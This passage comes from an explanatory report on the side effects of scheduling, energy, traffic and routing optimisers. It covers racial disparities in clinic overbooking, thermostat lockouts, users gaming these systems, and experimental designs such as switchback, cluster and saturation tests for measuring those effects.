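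Their illustration has five patients and four half-hour slots between 9 and 11 a.m. Suppose three of the patients each have a 60% chance of attending and the other two each a 90% chance. Suppose also that every appointment lasts 30 minutes and the clinic double-books the 9 a.m. slot. If both 9 a.m. patients come, one waits half an hour, and each later patient also starts late until someone misses an appointment.

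| Order of patients, by chance of attending | Average wait, 60% patients (minutes) | Average wait, 90% patients (minutes) | Expected total waiting (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% together, then 60%, 90%, 90% | 9.6 | 6.2 | 28.4 |
| 60% and 60% together, then 90%, 60%, 90% | 9.2 | 8.3 | 31.6 |
| 90% and 90% together, then 60%, 60%, 60% | 15.9 | 13.5 | 52.9 |

The averages cover only patients who attend. The doctor's expected idle time and overtime are the same in every row, so the optimiser picks the first row, which has the least waiting. It puts all three 60% patients in the double-booked slot or right after it, and those who attend wait 56% longer than the others. Double-booking the two most reliable patients instead would make both groups wait longer.

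### The difference by race

In the United States, low-income patients have been more likely to miss appointments or arrive late, and Black patients are more likely to have low incomes. An optimiser can therefore give Black patients the worst slots even if it never receives information about race. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients in data from a large specialty clinic. The forecasts may be accurate for groups but unfair to individuals. If a model uses postcode and income, a patient who has never missed an appointment can be rated unlikely to attend because of where they live.

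Samorani and colleagues tested an optimiser that minimised the wait of the racial group with the longest expected wait, instead of minimising everyone's waiting time. If the two groups in the example were racial groups, this objective would select the middle row of the table. The gap between the groups shrinks from 3.4 minutes to 0.9, and total waiting rises by about three minutes. The gap shrinks mostly because the 90% patients wait longer, while the wait for each 60% patient falls by less than half a minute.

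In the researchers' tests on simulated and real data, the new objective eliminated the racial disparity and produced schedules about as efficient as those of the standard method. None of the methods they tried that did not use race was both fair and efficient. Shanklin and colleagues explain that removing postcode, income and employment from the model makes its forecasts less accurate. Another option is to reserve some good slots, say 20%, for the third of patients with the highest risk of not attending, but this helps Black patients only to the extent that risk and race are correlated.

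Using race directly raises legal questions. Shanklin and colleagues write that American rules restrict its explicit use in housing, lending and hiring but not in healthcare. Guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration in 2019 advise against using racial data for critical tasks such as diagnosis. The researchers think a ban on using race in scheduling is less likely, but they say courts have not settled how existing law applies to many uses of AI.

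### Do longer waits lead to missed appointments?

Shanklin and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a bad experience makes patients less willing to return. If a patient were double-booked because of a low attendance forecast, and the resulting long wait reduced their chance of attending from 60% to 55%, the next forecast would be lower and the optimiser would be more likely to double-book them again.

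Most of the evidence concerns the number of days between booking and appointment. In *Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics*, patients missed 8% of appointments booked up to a week ahead and 19% of those booked at least 60 days ahead. *Preoperative waiting time and no-show risk in day surgery* also found that patients with longer waits were more likely to miss appointments, after adjusting for demographic, economic and clinical differences. But *Evaluation of Patient No-Shows in a Tertiary Hospital*, which covers 1.25 million appointments, found the highest no-show rate, 8.1%, among those booked less than eight days ahead.

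These comparisons cannot show that the delay caused the absences, because patients with less urgent problems may both book further ahead and care less about attending. *An innovative model of access and triage to reduce waiting* provides stronger evidence from an epilepsy clinic, where missed first appointments fell from 41% to 29% after it reorganised its bookings to cut waiting. But the study compared periods before and after the change, so something else could have contributed.

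Overbooking adds minutes to the wait at the clinic, which may affect patients differently from waiting weeks for an appointment. In *Implementation of repeat HIV testing during pregnancy in Kenya*, health workers said that long queues could discourage women from coming back, especially mothers with small children. These interviews make it plausible that overbooking leads to more missed appointments, but they do not measure the effect. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* found that missed appointments and waits of over an hour both varied with family income and the number of caregivers. Long waits could have caused the missed appointments, or poverty could have caused both separately. A direct test would randomly assign waiting times to patients with the same predicted risk of missing an appointment and record who returned.

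### Thermostats under remote control

In June 2021, customers in Texas complained that demand-response events had warmed their homes without their knowledge. KHOU, a Houston television station, reported that they had enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, which offered entry into a prize draw in return for permission to raise their thermostat settings by up to four degrees Fahrenheit. EnergyHub, which ran the programme, said every participant had agreed to the terms and could opt out of any event. But customers who accept such terms while setting up a thermostat may have forgotten them by the time an event occurs.

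In August 2022, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado households out of their thermostats for several hours during what it called an energy emergency. The main complaint was that customers could not override the thermostat adjustment, which many of them wanted to do that day. According to the Denver7 television station, these customers had joined a programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards. Xcel stressed that the programme was voluntary and said this was the first time in six years that participants had been unable to override an adjustment.

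An operator can reduce the discomfort by cooling homes before an event begins, which is called pre-cooling. Suppose a house warms by 1°C an hour with the air conditioning off, and the event lasts three hours. A house that starts at 24°C reaches 27°C, but if the operator first cools it to 22°C, it reaches only 25°C. However, people at home spend part of the afternoon in a colder house than they asked for, and the system uses extra electricity before the event. A poorly insulated house that warms by 2°C an hour would still reach 28°C after pre-cooling, so the same command can cause more discomfort in some homes than in others.

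When some households override an event, the reduction in demand can fall short of the forecast by more than their share of the total. Suppose 1,000 air conditioners use an average of 2 kW each on a hot afternoon and 0.5 kW during an event, for a forecast reduction of 1,500 kW. If 200 households override, their units run at their full 3 kW because the homes are already warm. The other 800 households save 1,200 kW, but the 200 use 200 kW more than normal. The total reduction is therefore 1,000 kW, a third less than forecast, though only a fifth of households overrode the event.

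Households whose homes heat up fastest have the most reason to override. A lockout restores the forecast reduction by removing their protection, and the operator loses overrides that could have shown that the event was too severe. The OptimizEV charging pilot let participants opt out, and Alexeenko and Bitar found that those who did mostly had little flexibility to offer. This suggests that opt-outs may reduce the flexibility available to an operator by less than their number implies, although a delayed car charge is easier to tolerate than a hot bedroom.

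People can also lose control without signing up for anything. San Diego installed roughly 3,000 smart streetlights to help with traffic and parking. Government Technology reports that residents objected after learning that police would have access to the camera footage. Pittsburgh's pedestrian cameras could raise a similar concern, since accounting for people the target left out can require collecting more data about them.

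### How people work around the system

False answers from customers are harder for an operator to detect than thermostat overrides. Alexeenko and Bitar cite data from the Adaptive Charging Network Project, in which drivers told the charging software when they would leave. Drivers often gave a time earlier than they actually left, by more than several hours on average. Giving an early time made the car more likely to be ready, and unlike OptimizEV's menu of deadlines, the project gave drivers no financial reason to be accurate.

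If a car will be parked for six hours longer than it needs to charge, but its driver claims to be leaving three hours earlier than planned, the software can use only three of those spare hours. An operator who noticed the pattern could add three hours to every stated departure time, but an honest driver might then return to a partly charged car and start stating earlier times too.

Drivers can also distort data by acting together. In 2019 WJLA, a television station in Washington, D.C., reported that ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same time, shortly before passengers arrived. The apps registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers logged back on. If the operator forecasts supply from these records, it will predict shortages when plenty of drivers are nearby. It may then raise fares to attract more drivers to the airport, leaving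 passengers elsewhere waiting longer.

Kulynych and colleagues use the term "protective optimization technologies" for tools that let people affected by a system reduce its harms without the operator's cooperation. These tools may correct a harm, shift it away from the people affected or expose it. The researchers examine using them to counter the congestion that navigation apps cause and to help loan applicants whose credit scores disadvantage them. They argue that making an algorithm fairer to its users is not enough, because the operator may not know or care about harm to others. For example, a home-rental platform could treat all its guests equally and still raise rents for the neighbours.

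Some ways of protecting a street from traffic change the real conditions that a system measures. When Los Angeles made Baxter Street one-way, navigation apps could include the new restriction and still forecast travel times correctly. Other ways put false information into the system. If residents reported a crash that never happened, an app might divert drivers from a clear road, and its operator might then give less weight to all crash reports, including true ones. Both approaches can push cars onto the next street, whose residents may have less time or technical skill to keep traffic away.

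### The operator's case

A road, clinic or power grid with limited capacity cannot serve everyone at once, so the operator has to ration it. Giving one street a longer green light means a longer red light for another. Clinics that do not overbook avoid long waits in the waiting room, but other patients may then spend longer on the waiting list, where waiting-room statistics do not count them. *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* (Parente, Salvatore and colleagues, 2018) notes that missed appointments lengthen waiting lists and waste staff time.

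Forecasts can also improve on cruder ways of rationing appointments. *Decision analysis framework for predicting no-shows to appointments using machine learning algorithms* cites a comparison of overbooking with and without predictions of who would attend. Using predictions reduced patients' waiting time by at least 6%, staff overtime by 27% and total costs by 3%. The average patient gained, but some may have waited longer.

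If an electricity company doesn't adjust thermostats, it may have to use rolling blackouts, which cut off cooling completely, even in homes that never joined a programme. Similarly, drivers whom Google Maps rerouted lost about half a minute each to help speed up traffic for others. Such trades are easiest to defend when each loss is small and falls on different people each time. They become harder to defend when losses accumulate, as they do for a patient who waits ten extra minutes at every monthly appointment and so loses two hours a year. The same change can also harm some people more than others, since an indoor temperature that most adults can tolerate may be dangerous for an infant or someone who is ill.

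### Compensation and the right to refuse

Payment can make a loss acceptable if people know what they are giving up and the amount reflects it. An annual payment like Xcel's $25 is the same however many events take place and however much the house warms. With ten events in a year, it comes to $2.50 per event. A payment based on the length of each event or the rise in temperature would match the loss more closely and give the operator a reason to use events sparingly.

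Payment also tends to attract people who need the money, so poorer households may take on more of the discomfort. Alexeenko and Bitar point out that customers with low incomes are generally less able to accept the risk of an unexpectedly high bill when prices change with demand. A fixed discount agreed in advance, as in OptimizEV, avoids that risk. But contracts with customers do not compensate bystanders, and pedestrians and double-booked patients usually receive nothing for waiting.

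A right to opt out protects people only if they know about it and can use it when it matters. Patients may not know that the clinic has double-booked them, and a pedestrian cannot opt out of a traffic signal. Opting out also shifts the burden to other people. If an operator needs a reduction of 1,200 kW from 1,000 homes, each has to cut 1.2 kW. If 400 opt out, each of the remaining 600 has to cut 2 kW, which in the earlier example means switching the air conditioning off completely. The operator therefore needs spare participants, or another source of power, before it can promise that anyone may opt out.

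### Limits on individual losses

An operator can also limit how much any one person loses. For example, an optimiser can minimise the average wait under the constraint that no individual wait exceeds a fixed limit. A clinic could rule out double-booking the same patient twice in a row, and an electricity company could stop an event in any home that reaches a set temperature.

Traffic engineers have tried different ways to account for pedestrians in max-pressure control, which gives the green light to movements with long queues approaching the junction and short queues on the road beyond it. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes one version that serves pedestrians once they have waited for a set time and another that adds their queues to the calculation. In simulations, adding pedestrian queues gave the lower total delay per person at every level of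 traffic tested. The waiting limit, if set long enough, let the junction handle more vehicles before queues grew out of control.

Neither result shows the longest time a pedestrian waited. If a signal compares only queue sizes, one person facing a steady stream of cars can be kept waiting indefinitely, whereas a limit on waiting time guarantees a turn. But a limit may be impossible to meet when demand is very high. If too many homes reach the maximum temperature during a heatwave, the electricity company will miss its planned reduction in demand and must find power elsewhere or cut off some customers. The limit is still useful then, because the operator has to decide in advance what happens when there is not enough capacity.

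### Who sets the target

Karen Lightman, who directed the Carnegie Mellon institute behind Surtrac's deployment, told Mobility Lab that researchers could predict the results of different priorities, but policymakers and the public had to choose between them. For example, a signal can stay green for two more seconds to let a cyclist through, but people on the other street then wait longer. A signal that counts vehicles also gives a bus with 40 passengers the same weight as a car with one. Pittsburgh did broaden its aims. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reports that the planned expansion to nearly 150 more junctions was also meant to reduce idling by city buses.

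Pedestrians influenced the target only after the system was in use, though, and only because they complained. Consulting people beforehand could reveal an omission before it affects anyone, but according to a commentary from Carnegie Mellon University, people who attend meetings at City Hall do not always represent the community. Operators would also have to seek out people who are unlikely to come, such as patients who have stopped making appointments, and describe the choice in terms they can judge. Few residents could say whether a weight of 2 on pedestrian delay is right, but many would have a view on whether to halve the wait at a crossing if that meant a quarter fewer vehicles got through.

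## Measuring side effects by experiment

To weigh a shorter wait at a crossing against slower traffic, residents need to know what the new signal timings would do. Software companies usually answer such questions with an A/B test. They give a new version of the system (B) to a random group of users, leave the rest on the old version (A) and compare the average results. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike. On shared infrastructure, however, each group changes the conditions that the other faces, so the comparison can make a harmful change look beneficial, or the reverse.

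### An A/B test on the two roads

Suppose all 1,000 drivers from the suburb take the main road, and the trip takes 40 minutes. The operator tests a new version of the app on 100 of them, chosen at random, and it tells them to take the back road. Those drivers take 35 minutes and the other 900 take 38, so the advice appears to save three minutes. If the operator then gives all 1,000 drivers the same advice, the trip takes 80 minutes.

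The 900 drivers in the control group had a clearer road than they would have had without the new version, because 100 cars had left it. The 100 drivers with the new version had the back road almost to themselves, which would not be the case if everyone had it. Repeating the test on more mornings would make the three-minute estimate more precise without fixing either problem.

Statisticians call this problem interference, the effect of one participant's treatment on another participant's outcome. The operator needs to know the total effect:

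total effect = average outcome if everyone has the new version − average outcome if nobody does.

On the two roads, it is 80 − 40 = 40 extra minutes. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) notes that this quantity has a clear meaning even if nobody knows how participants affect each other. It is hard to estimate because the operator can observe only one of the two situations at a time.

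### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment turns a policy on and off for a whole system over successive periods. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes a ride-hailing company with a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers get the new fares, they change how they work, which affects the drivers on the old fares. The company can avoid this by switching the whole city at once.

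In their design, the operator flips a fair coin at the start of each block of time to decide which version the city gets. An earlier version can still affect later periods, which is called carryover. If carryover lasts m periods, a period is informative only if the same version also ran in the m periods before it. The estimate from T periods is

1/(T − m) × sum over t of [Yₜ × Nₜ / P(Nₜ) − Yₜ × Oₜ / P(Oₜ)], for t from m + 1 to T.

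- Yₜ is the average outcome in period t.
- Nₜ is 1 if the new version ran in period t and the m periods before it, and 0 otherwise. Oₜ is the same for the old version.
- P is the probability that the coin flips produce such a run. Dividing by it gives more weight to runs that were unlikely to occur.

Suppose the app's operator flips a coin on each of four mornings, carryover lasts one morning, and the result is new, new, old, old. Only the second and fourth mornings count, because each has the same assignment as the morning before. Two new mornings in a row had a probability of 1/4, as did two old ones, so the estimate is (4 × 80 − 4 × 40) / 3, or 53 minutes. The average estimate over all 16 possible sequences is 40 minutes, the true effect, but the estimate from a single short experiment can be far from it.

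The method assumes that people do not react to the schedule in advance, so the operator should not publish it. It also assumes that carryover ends after m periods. Bojinov and colleagues cite research in which the effect of surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, typically faded after one or two hours. If the operator sets m too low, periods that it counts as purely new are still affected by the old version, while setting m too high wastes data. Bojinov and colleagues also propose running several switchbacks to estimate how long carryover lasts.

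### Carryover and the length of a block

Suppose new signal timings shorten trips by four minutes, but in the first hour after any switch, trip times are halfway between their old and new levels. The operator flips a coin every hour to choose the timings, then compares the average trip times. About half the hours under each set of timings follow an hour under the other, so the new timings appear to save three minutes instead of four, and the old timings appear to save one minute instead of none. The measured difference is two minutes, half the true effect. If the operator flipped the coin every four hours instead, the measured difference would be 3.5 minutes.

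However, longer blocks leave fewer independent comparisons. The table shows this trade-off for a two-week experiment with two hours of carryover, using the estimate that excludes mixed periods.

| New coin flip every | Coin flips in two weeks | Hours the estimate can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 336 | 25% |
| 2 hours | 168 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 84 | 75% |
| 24 hours | 14 | 96% |

Bojinov and colleagues prove that the design with the best worst-case precision uses blocks as long as the carryover, except for the first and last, which are twice as long. Here the operator would flip a coin about every two hours, whether data are recorded hourly or half-hourly. The worst case may not be typical, however. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) extends the method to separate coin flips for many products or places. It notes that small experiments are often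 more precise if the operator keeps the numbers of treated and untreated units equal.

Switching between versions on a fixed schedule can also cause errors. If a ride-hailing company alternates versions every hour, the period from 8 to 9 a.m. gets the same version every day, and the morning peak can look like an effect of that version. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) therefore makes the length of each block random. Some blocks end before carryover has faded, and most of the others end soon after it has. In Google's experiment, Arora and Kreidieh alternated the routing daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday got both versions in turn, but a pattern that repeats every two weeks could still line up with the schedule.

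When the policy is meant to be temporary, an experiment should measure carryover rather than discard it. Suppose a utility adjusts thermostats in alternate three-hour blocks. Load falls from 100 kW to 70 kW during each event and rebounds to 130 kW in the next block. Comparing event blocks with rebound blocks gives a reduction of 60 kW, although average load has not changed. If the utility also had normal blocks for comparison, it could discard the rebound blocks and get the correct reduction of 30 kW during events, but it would miss the rebound. The utility should instead compare whole days with and without an event, and record peak load as well as average load.

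### Bias and variance

An estimate can be wrong because the design pushes it in one direction (bias) or because chance moves it around (variance). The two combine as

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

In the signal example, the simple hourly comparison has a bias of two minutes. If its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is half a minute, its expected squared error is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Four-hour blocks have a bias of half a minute. If their standard error is one minute, their expected squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Running both experiments four times as long would halve the standard errors and reduce the expected squared errors to 4.06 and 0.5. The hourly comparison would barely improve because nearly all its error is bias.

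Greater precision can make a biased result more misleading. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) simulates a policy with a true effect of +20. With strong carryover, the estimate falls to between −18 and −20. Statistical adjustments that narrow the margin of error leave this bias in place, so the analyst is more likely to conclude confidently that a helpful policy is harmful. For example, an estimate of −19 is inconclusive with a standard error of 15, but looks like clear evidence of harm with a standard error of 5.

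Several methods from 2026 try to improve precision while allowing for carryover. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) deals with experiments run in many areas at once. In each period, its method balances the treated and untreated areas on their earlier results, and it compares areas that have stayed on the same version. The theory covers carryover that lasts a limited time, and the paper leaves effects that spread between areas for later work.

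*Neyman Jackknife* (2026) estimates the margin of error when outcomes affect each other. One of its simulations discards the start of each block (the burn-in). There, a simpler method that assumes carryover ends within the burn-in seemed a reasonable approximation only once the burn-in reached about 25 time steps. An operator who discards too little data may therefore misjudge the uncertainty as well as the effect.

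### Randomising by area or network

An operator can also keep the versions apart by using them in different places. In a cluster experiment, the operator divides people into groups whose members are affected mostly by one another, then randomly assigns a version to each group. Homes on the same transformer are a natural cluster for testing a charging tariff, because their combined load determines whether the transformer overheats.

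*Graph cluster randomization* (2013) applies this to social networks by giving everyone in a cluster of closely connected people the same version. The estimator has the same form as in a switchback, with people in place of periods. The analyst uses a person's outcome only if enough of their contacts have the same version as they do, and divides it by the probability of that happening. For someone with ten contacts, the chance that all 11 people get the new version is 1 in 2,048 if each is assigned by a separate coin flip, but 1 in 2 if they are all in one cluster.

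The estimate is unbiased only if the analyst is right about who affects whom. Suppose a new routing policy would shorten trips by ten minutes if the whole city used it. Seven of those minutes come from using it on a district's own roads and three from using it in neighbouring districts. If on average half of each district's neighbours are treated, trips shorten by 8.5 minutes in treated districts and 1.5 minutes in the others. The difference between the two groups is seven minutes, which leaves out the three minutes that come from neighbouring districts.

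An analyst can try to avoid this by counting only places whose neighbours all have the same version, but few places may qualify. If a street's traffic depends on eight districts, each assigned independently with even odds, the chance that all eight get the new version is 1 in 256. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) shows that clustering removes this difficulty only when the clusters match the real pattern of interference. City traffic rarely fits separate clusters, because many trips cross several districts.

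The 2018 paper on regression adjustments makes a similar point about densely connected networks. It proposes using regression to estimate how outcomes depend on other people's treatment, then predicting the results if everyone were treated and if nobody were. The prediction is reliable only if the regression accounts for the relevant influences.

Even well-separated clusters can share a national electricity price. A trial on a few hundred transformers could measure local overloads but would hardly move that price, so it would miss the price response that spread out charging in Hirth's model.

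### Varying the share of people treated

If everyone in a cluster has the same version, the experiment cannot show how treated people affect untreated ones. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) notes that perfect clusters can make this effect impossible to estimate. A saturation design addresses the problem by randomly assigning each area a share, such as 0%, 10% or 50%, and then randomly choosing that share of its people to treat.

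The analyst can compare treated and untreated people in the same area, as in an A/B test. Comparing untreated people there with those in 0% areas shows the effect on people without the new version, and comparing the averages for whole areas shows the effect on everyone. On the two roads, different shares would give these results:

| Share sent to the back road | Treated drivers (minutes) | Untreated drivers (minutes) | A/B difference (minutes) | Average for everyone (minutes) |
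|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 40 | none | 40 |
| 1% | 30.5 | 39.8 | −9.3 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 35 | 38 | −3 | 37.7 |
| 20% | 40 | 36 | +4 | 36.8 |
| 50% | 55 | 30 | +25 | 42.5 |
| 100% | 80 | none | none | 80 |

At 20%, the A/B difference makes the advice look harmful, although the average trip is the shortest in the table. The treated drivers are no worse off than before the experiment, and the untreated ones save four minutes.

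The design assumes that areas do not affect each other and that only the share of people treated matters, not which people they are. The second assumption fails if, for instance, the treated drivers in one area all work at the same factory and leave at the same time. An operator also needs many areas to test several shares precisely.

Extrapolating beyond the largest tested share is risky. A straight line through the averages at 0% and 10% would predict a 17-minute trip at 100%. A curve through the averages at 0%, 10% and 20% would predict the correct 80 minutes, but only because each road's delay rises linearly in this example.

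### Tests of systems that learn from each other's data

Two versions of a system can interfere with each other in a test even if their users never meet. Suppose a bike-share operator tests a new forecasting model that sometimes supplies extra bikes to measure unmet demand. If the old model trains on the same records, its forecasts also begin to account for riders who previously couldn't get a bike, and its stocking improves. The test then shows little difference between the models, although the old one would have kept underestimating demand without the new model's data.

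*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies this problem, known as symbiosis bias, in learning algorithms that balance trying new options against using the best known one. It examines when an A/B test still leads the operator to choose the better algorithm. The paper also describes Si's correction, which weights each training record by the probability that the old or the new algorithm produced it. *BAFF* (2026) proposes filters to reduce the same kind of interference in tests of automated bidding for online advertisements.

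The operator could also train each model only on data from the users assigned to it. This stops the models from learning from each other's users, but each model has less data than it would have after a full launch.

### Measuring the effect of a forecast

The most direct way to measure how much a forecast changes the outcome it predicts is to withhold the forecast, or not act on it, in a small random share of cases.

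For example, a smart charger might leave a car's battery low when it predicts that the car will stay at home. On a random 5% of the days with this prediction, it fills the battery anyway. Suppose the car stays at home on 95% of the low-battery days but only 80% of the full-battery days. The low battery therefore kept the car at home on about 15% of the low-battery days, and those days counted as correct predictions. With 1,000 full-battery days, the 80% would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

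This works because one household's trips barely affect another's. On a congested road, withholding a forecast from 5% of drivers would have the same problem as the A/B test.

Unplanned interruptions can sometimes replace a planned experiment. If the forecasting service fails for an afternoon, the operator can compare that afternoon with similar ones when it was working. But if the service tends to crash on the busiest days, the comparison will mix the effect of the forecast with that of high demand.

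### When logged data are enough

Operators would prefer to learn the effect of a forecast from records they already have. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, define the effect through

M(x, ŷ) = average outcome for cases with facts x if the operator sets the forecast to ŷ.

Logged data generally cannot show how a forecast affects behaviour if the model always gives the same forecast for the same facts. Suppose a car park's forecast equals last week's arrivals, x, and actual arrivals are always 0.9x. Demand may fall by 10% each week regardless of the forecast. Or 1.2x drivers might have come without a forecast, but each predicted arrival keeps 0.3 drivers away. More records from the old model would not show which explanation is right, because both would fit all of them. But if x is 100 and a new model forecasts 50, 90 drivers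 would arrive under the first explanation and 105 under the second.

The paper gives three conditions under which logged data can identify the effect.

| Condition | Why it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts contain randomness | Similar cases received different forecasts | The random changes may be too small to cover the new model's forecasts |
| The forecast depends on the facts in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise would | A pattern in the outcome that matches the extra complexity must come from the forecast | The outcome may have the same pattern for another reason |
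| The forecast has separate categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk" | Cases just above and below a cut-off are similar but received different forecasts | The effect may differ for cases far from the cut-off |

The second condition also requires the forecast's effect to add to the effect of the facts in a fixed proportion. For example, if demand without the forecast would rise in a straight line with temperature, but the forecast follows a curve, any curve in actual demand must come from the forecast.

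When forecasts are categories, the analyst can estimate their effect for every case only if the effects of the facts and the forecast also add together. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate it only near the cut-off. A clinic that phones patients with at least a 50% predicted chance of missing an appointment could learn how calls affect patients near 50%, but not those at 90%.

Randomising the response to a forecast can also help. If the clinic can call only half its high-risk patients and chooses them by lottery, it can measure the effect of the calls without changing any forecast. Operators may have good reasons not to randomise the forecast itself. In lending, for example, doing so could mean charging applicants random interest rates.

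All three conditions require a record of each forecast, so an operator that stores only the facts and the outcomes cannot use them. The theory also assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome of its own case, not other people or who uses the service, so it does not cover 1,000 drivers on the same road, where a forecast for one driver can affect the others.

In tests on partly simulated income data, adding the forecast to a model's inputs gave worse predictions when none of the conditions held, but any one of the conditions was enough to prevent this. The researchers still recommend using the method for small updates, because errors in the assumptions matter more when the new forecasts differ greatly from the old ones.

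### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much an operator can change people's behaviour or circumstances:

performative power = the largest value, over the actions available to the operator, of the average change per person.

The result depends on which population, actions and outcome the experimenter chooses. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 drivers on the main road use the app, and 180 of them will follow any advice. If the outcome is the route, the app can change it for 18% of drivers. If the outcome is travel time, sending all 180 to the back road shortens their trips by one minute and everyone else's by 3.6 minutes. The average saving is 3.1 minutes per driver, and most of the total time saved goes to drivers who did not follow the advice.

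The measure does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, and the paper treats harm as a separate question. The paper proves that an operator with little performative power can gain little accuracy by steering people. In one of its models, neither of two firms with interchangeable services has any power. But firms that coordinate can have much more power together than any of them has alone.

Nobody can test every possible action, but the measured effect of any one action is a lower limit on how large an effect a company could have. Google's experiment raised speeds on affected roads by about 0.35%, so the company could change speeds there by at least that much.

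Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of search engines in ordinary use. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and collected data from about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66%.

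Applying these figures to all users requires assuming that one person's results do not affect another's clicks, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider reasonable for search over a short time. The participants were also a small group who agreed to install the extension, so other people might respond more or less strongly. A similar extension for a navigation app could measure how often drivers follow its first suggestion, but not how long the trip would take if every driver followed it.

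### What short experiments miss

People may need months to adapt to a change. If commuters make 5% of their remaining adjustment each week, they will have made 19% of the full adjustment after four weeks and 74% after six months. A switchback such as Google's can miss this adjustment however long it runs. Someone who moves further out drives the longer commute on days with either version, so the effect cancels out of the comparison. Keeping whole areas on one version for a year would capture more of the adjustment, but people might move between areas, and few cities have enough separate areas to compare.

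Rare events are also hard to detect. A transformer that overloads on one day a year has about an 85% chance of showing no overload in a 60-day trial. If a new tariff doubles the risk, that chance is still about 72%. Testing many transformers helps, but less than it would if they overloaded independently, because the same cold evening can overload many at once. A trial held only in summer would not detect overloads caused by cold weather.

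A randomised experiment can reveal side effects only on outcomes that someone records. A navigation company may have precise travel times for its users but no data on pedestrians, ambulances or the next town, where the diverted cars may end up. The company has to arrange those measurements before the experiment starts, because it cannot later count the pedestrians who were waiting on the control days.

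## Finding side effects from operating data, simulation and outside audits

When an operator cannot randomise, it can search its records for signs of side effects or simulate the system before using it. Outsiders can never randomise, but they can collect data as users of the system. These methods rarely establish cause as firmly as a good experiment, but they can show where an experiment is worth running.

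### A checklist of feedback loops

Pagan and colleagues divide feedback loops into five types by what the system's decision changes. An operator can use the types as a checklist by asking what data would reveal each one.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Data to inspect | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system next | New, returning and departed users, by group and area | One group's share keeps falling |
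| Individual | What people are really like, such as their habits or needs | Surveys, or behaviour outside the system | Long-term users change in ways that similar non-users do not |
| Feature | The measurements that the model receives | The same quantity, measured independently | The recorded value moves but the independent one does not |
| Machine learning model | Which cases enter the training data | The share of cases with a recorded outcome, by decision | Nearly all new records come from places the system already favoured |
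| Outcome | What happens in the case that the model predicted | Similar cases that received different decisions | Outcomes differ with the decision, though the cases were alike |

The bike station that kept running out of bikes is an example of a machine learning model loop, because the number of bikes supplied limits how many rentals are recorded. A charger that leaves a battery low, and so keeps the car at home, creates an outcome loop. Identifying the type of loop helps in choosing a remedy. The bike operator needs data on unmet demand, while the charging company needs to know what owners do with a full battery.

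Some loops arise because people try to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues call these adversarial, without implying malice. Drivers who give a charger a falsely early departure time create a feature loop, because they change only the model's input. If drivers learn where a forecast sends parking wardens and park illegally elsewhere, they have changed their behaviour, so the loop is an individual one. Pagan and colleagues admit that the two types can be hard to tell apart.

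Several types can occur at once, and Pagan and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete beyond the cases they reviewed. Their diagram follows one person at a time through a decision, so it does not separately show the queue that forms when 1,000 people get the same advice. An operator of shared infrastructure also has to monitor the total load.

### Signals in the operator's records

An open-loop forecast gets worse as more people act on it. To test for this, an operator can record the forecast error each morning, along with n, the number of drivers who followed the advice, and fit the line

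error = a + b × n.

In the two-road example, the app forecast 30 minutes for the back road. The error is 1 minute with 20 followers, 5 minutes with 100 and 10 minutes with 200, so b is 3 seconds per follower. Rain can cause a false alarm because it slows every road and also leads more people to open the app, so the operator should compare mornings with similar weather and total traffic. The test doesn't work if the number of followers hardly varies.

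To find repeating swings, the operator can compare a series of load measurements with a copy of itself shifted by h steps:

r(h) = sum of (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₕ − m) / sum of (xₜ − m)².

Here xₜ is the load at step t and m is the average load. A value near 1 means that the load tends to return to the same level after h steps. The length of a swing can help identify its cause. Under the delay rule, a correction at the limit of stability produces swings that repeat every 4d + 2 steps, where d is the delay in steps. If an app corrects traffic every five minutes using data that are ten minutes old, d is 2 and each swing takes ten steps, or 50 minutes. A 50-minute rhythm would suggest late corrections, while a 24-hour rhythm is probably ordinary commuting. Subtracting the usual load for each hour and weekday removes most ordinary rhythms, but it also hides a rebound peak that forms at midnight every night.

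An electricity company can use smart meter data to calculate the coincidence factor for the same homes every month. A rising factor suggests that devices are synchronising, although a cold spell also raises it by making everyone heat at once. The factor can also rise while the load on the transformer falls. Suppose four homes each peak at 8 kW and their street peaks at 18 kW because two cars charge at a time, which gives a factor of 18/32, or 0.56. Slower charging then cuts each home's peak to 5 kW and the street's to 12 kW. The factor rises to 12/20, or 0.60, so the company should also track the street's peak in kilowatts. The company cannot tell from either figure whether any car was still uncharged in the morning.

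Records can also become less varied, as when traffic concentrates on fewer streets or one group of users leaves. A simple measure is the effective number of categories,

1 / (sum of p²),

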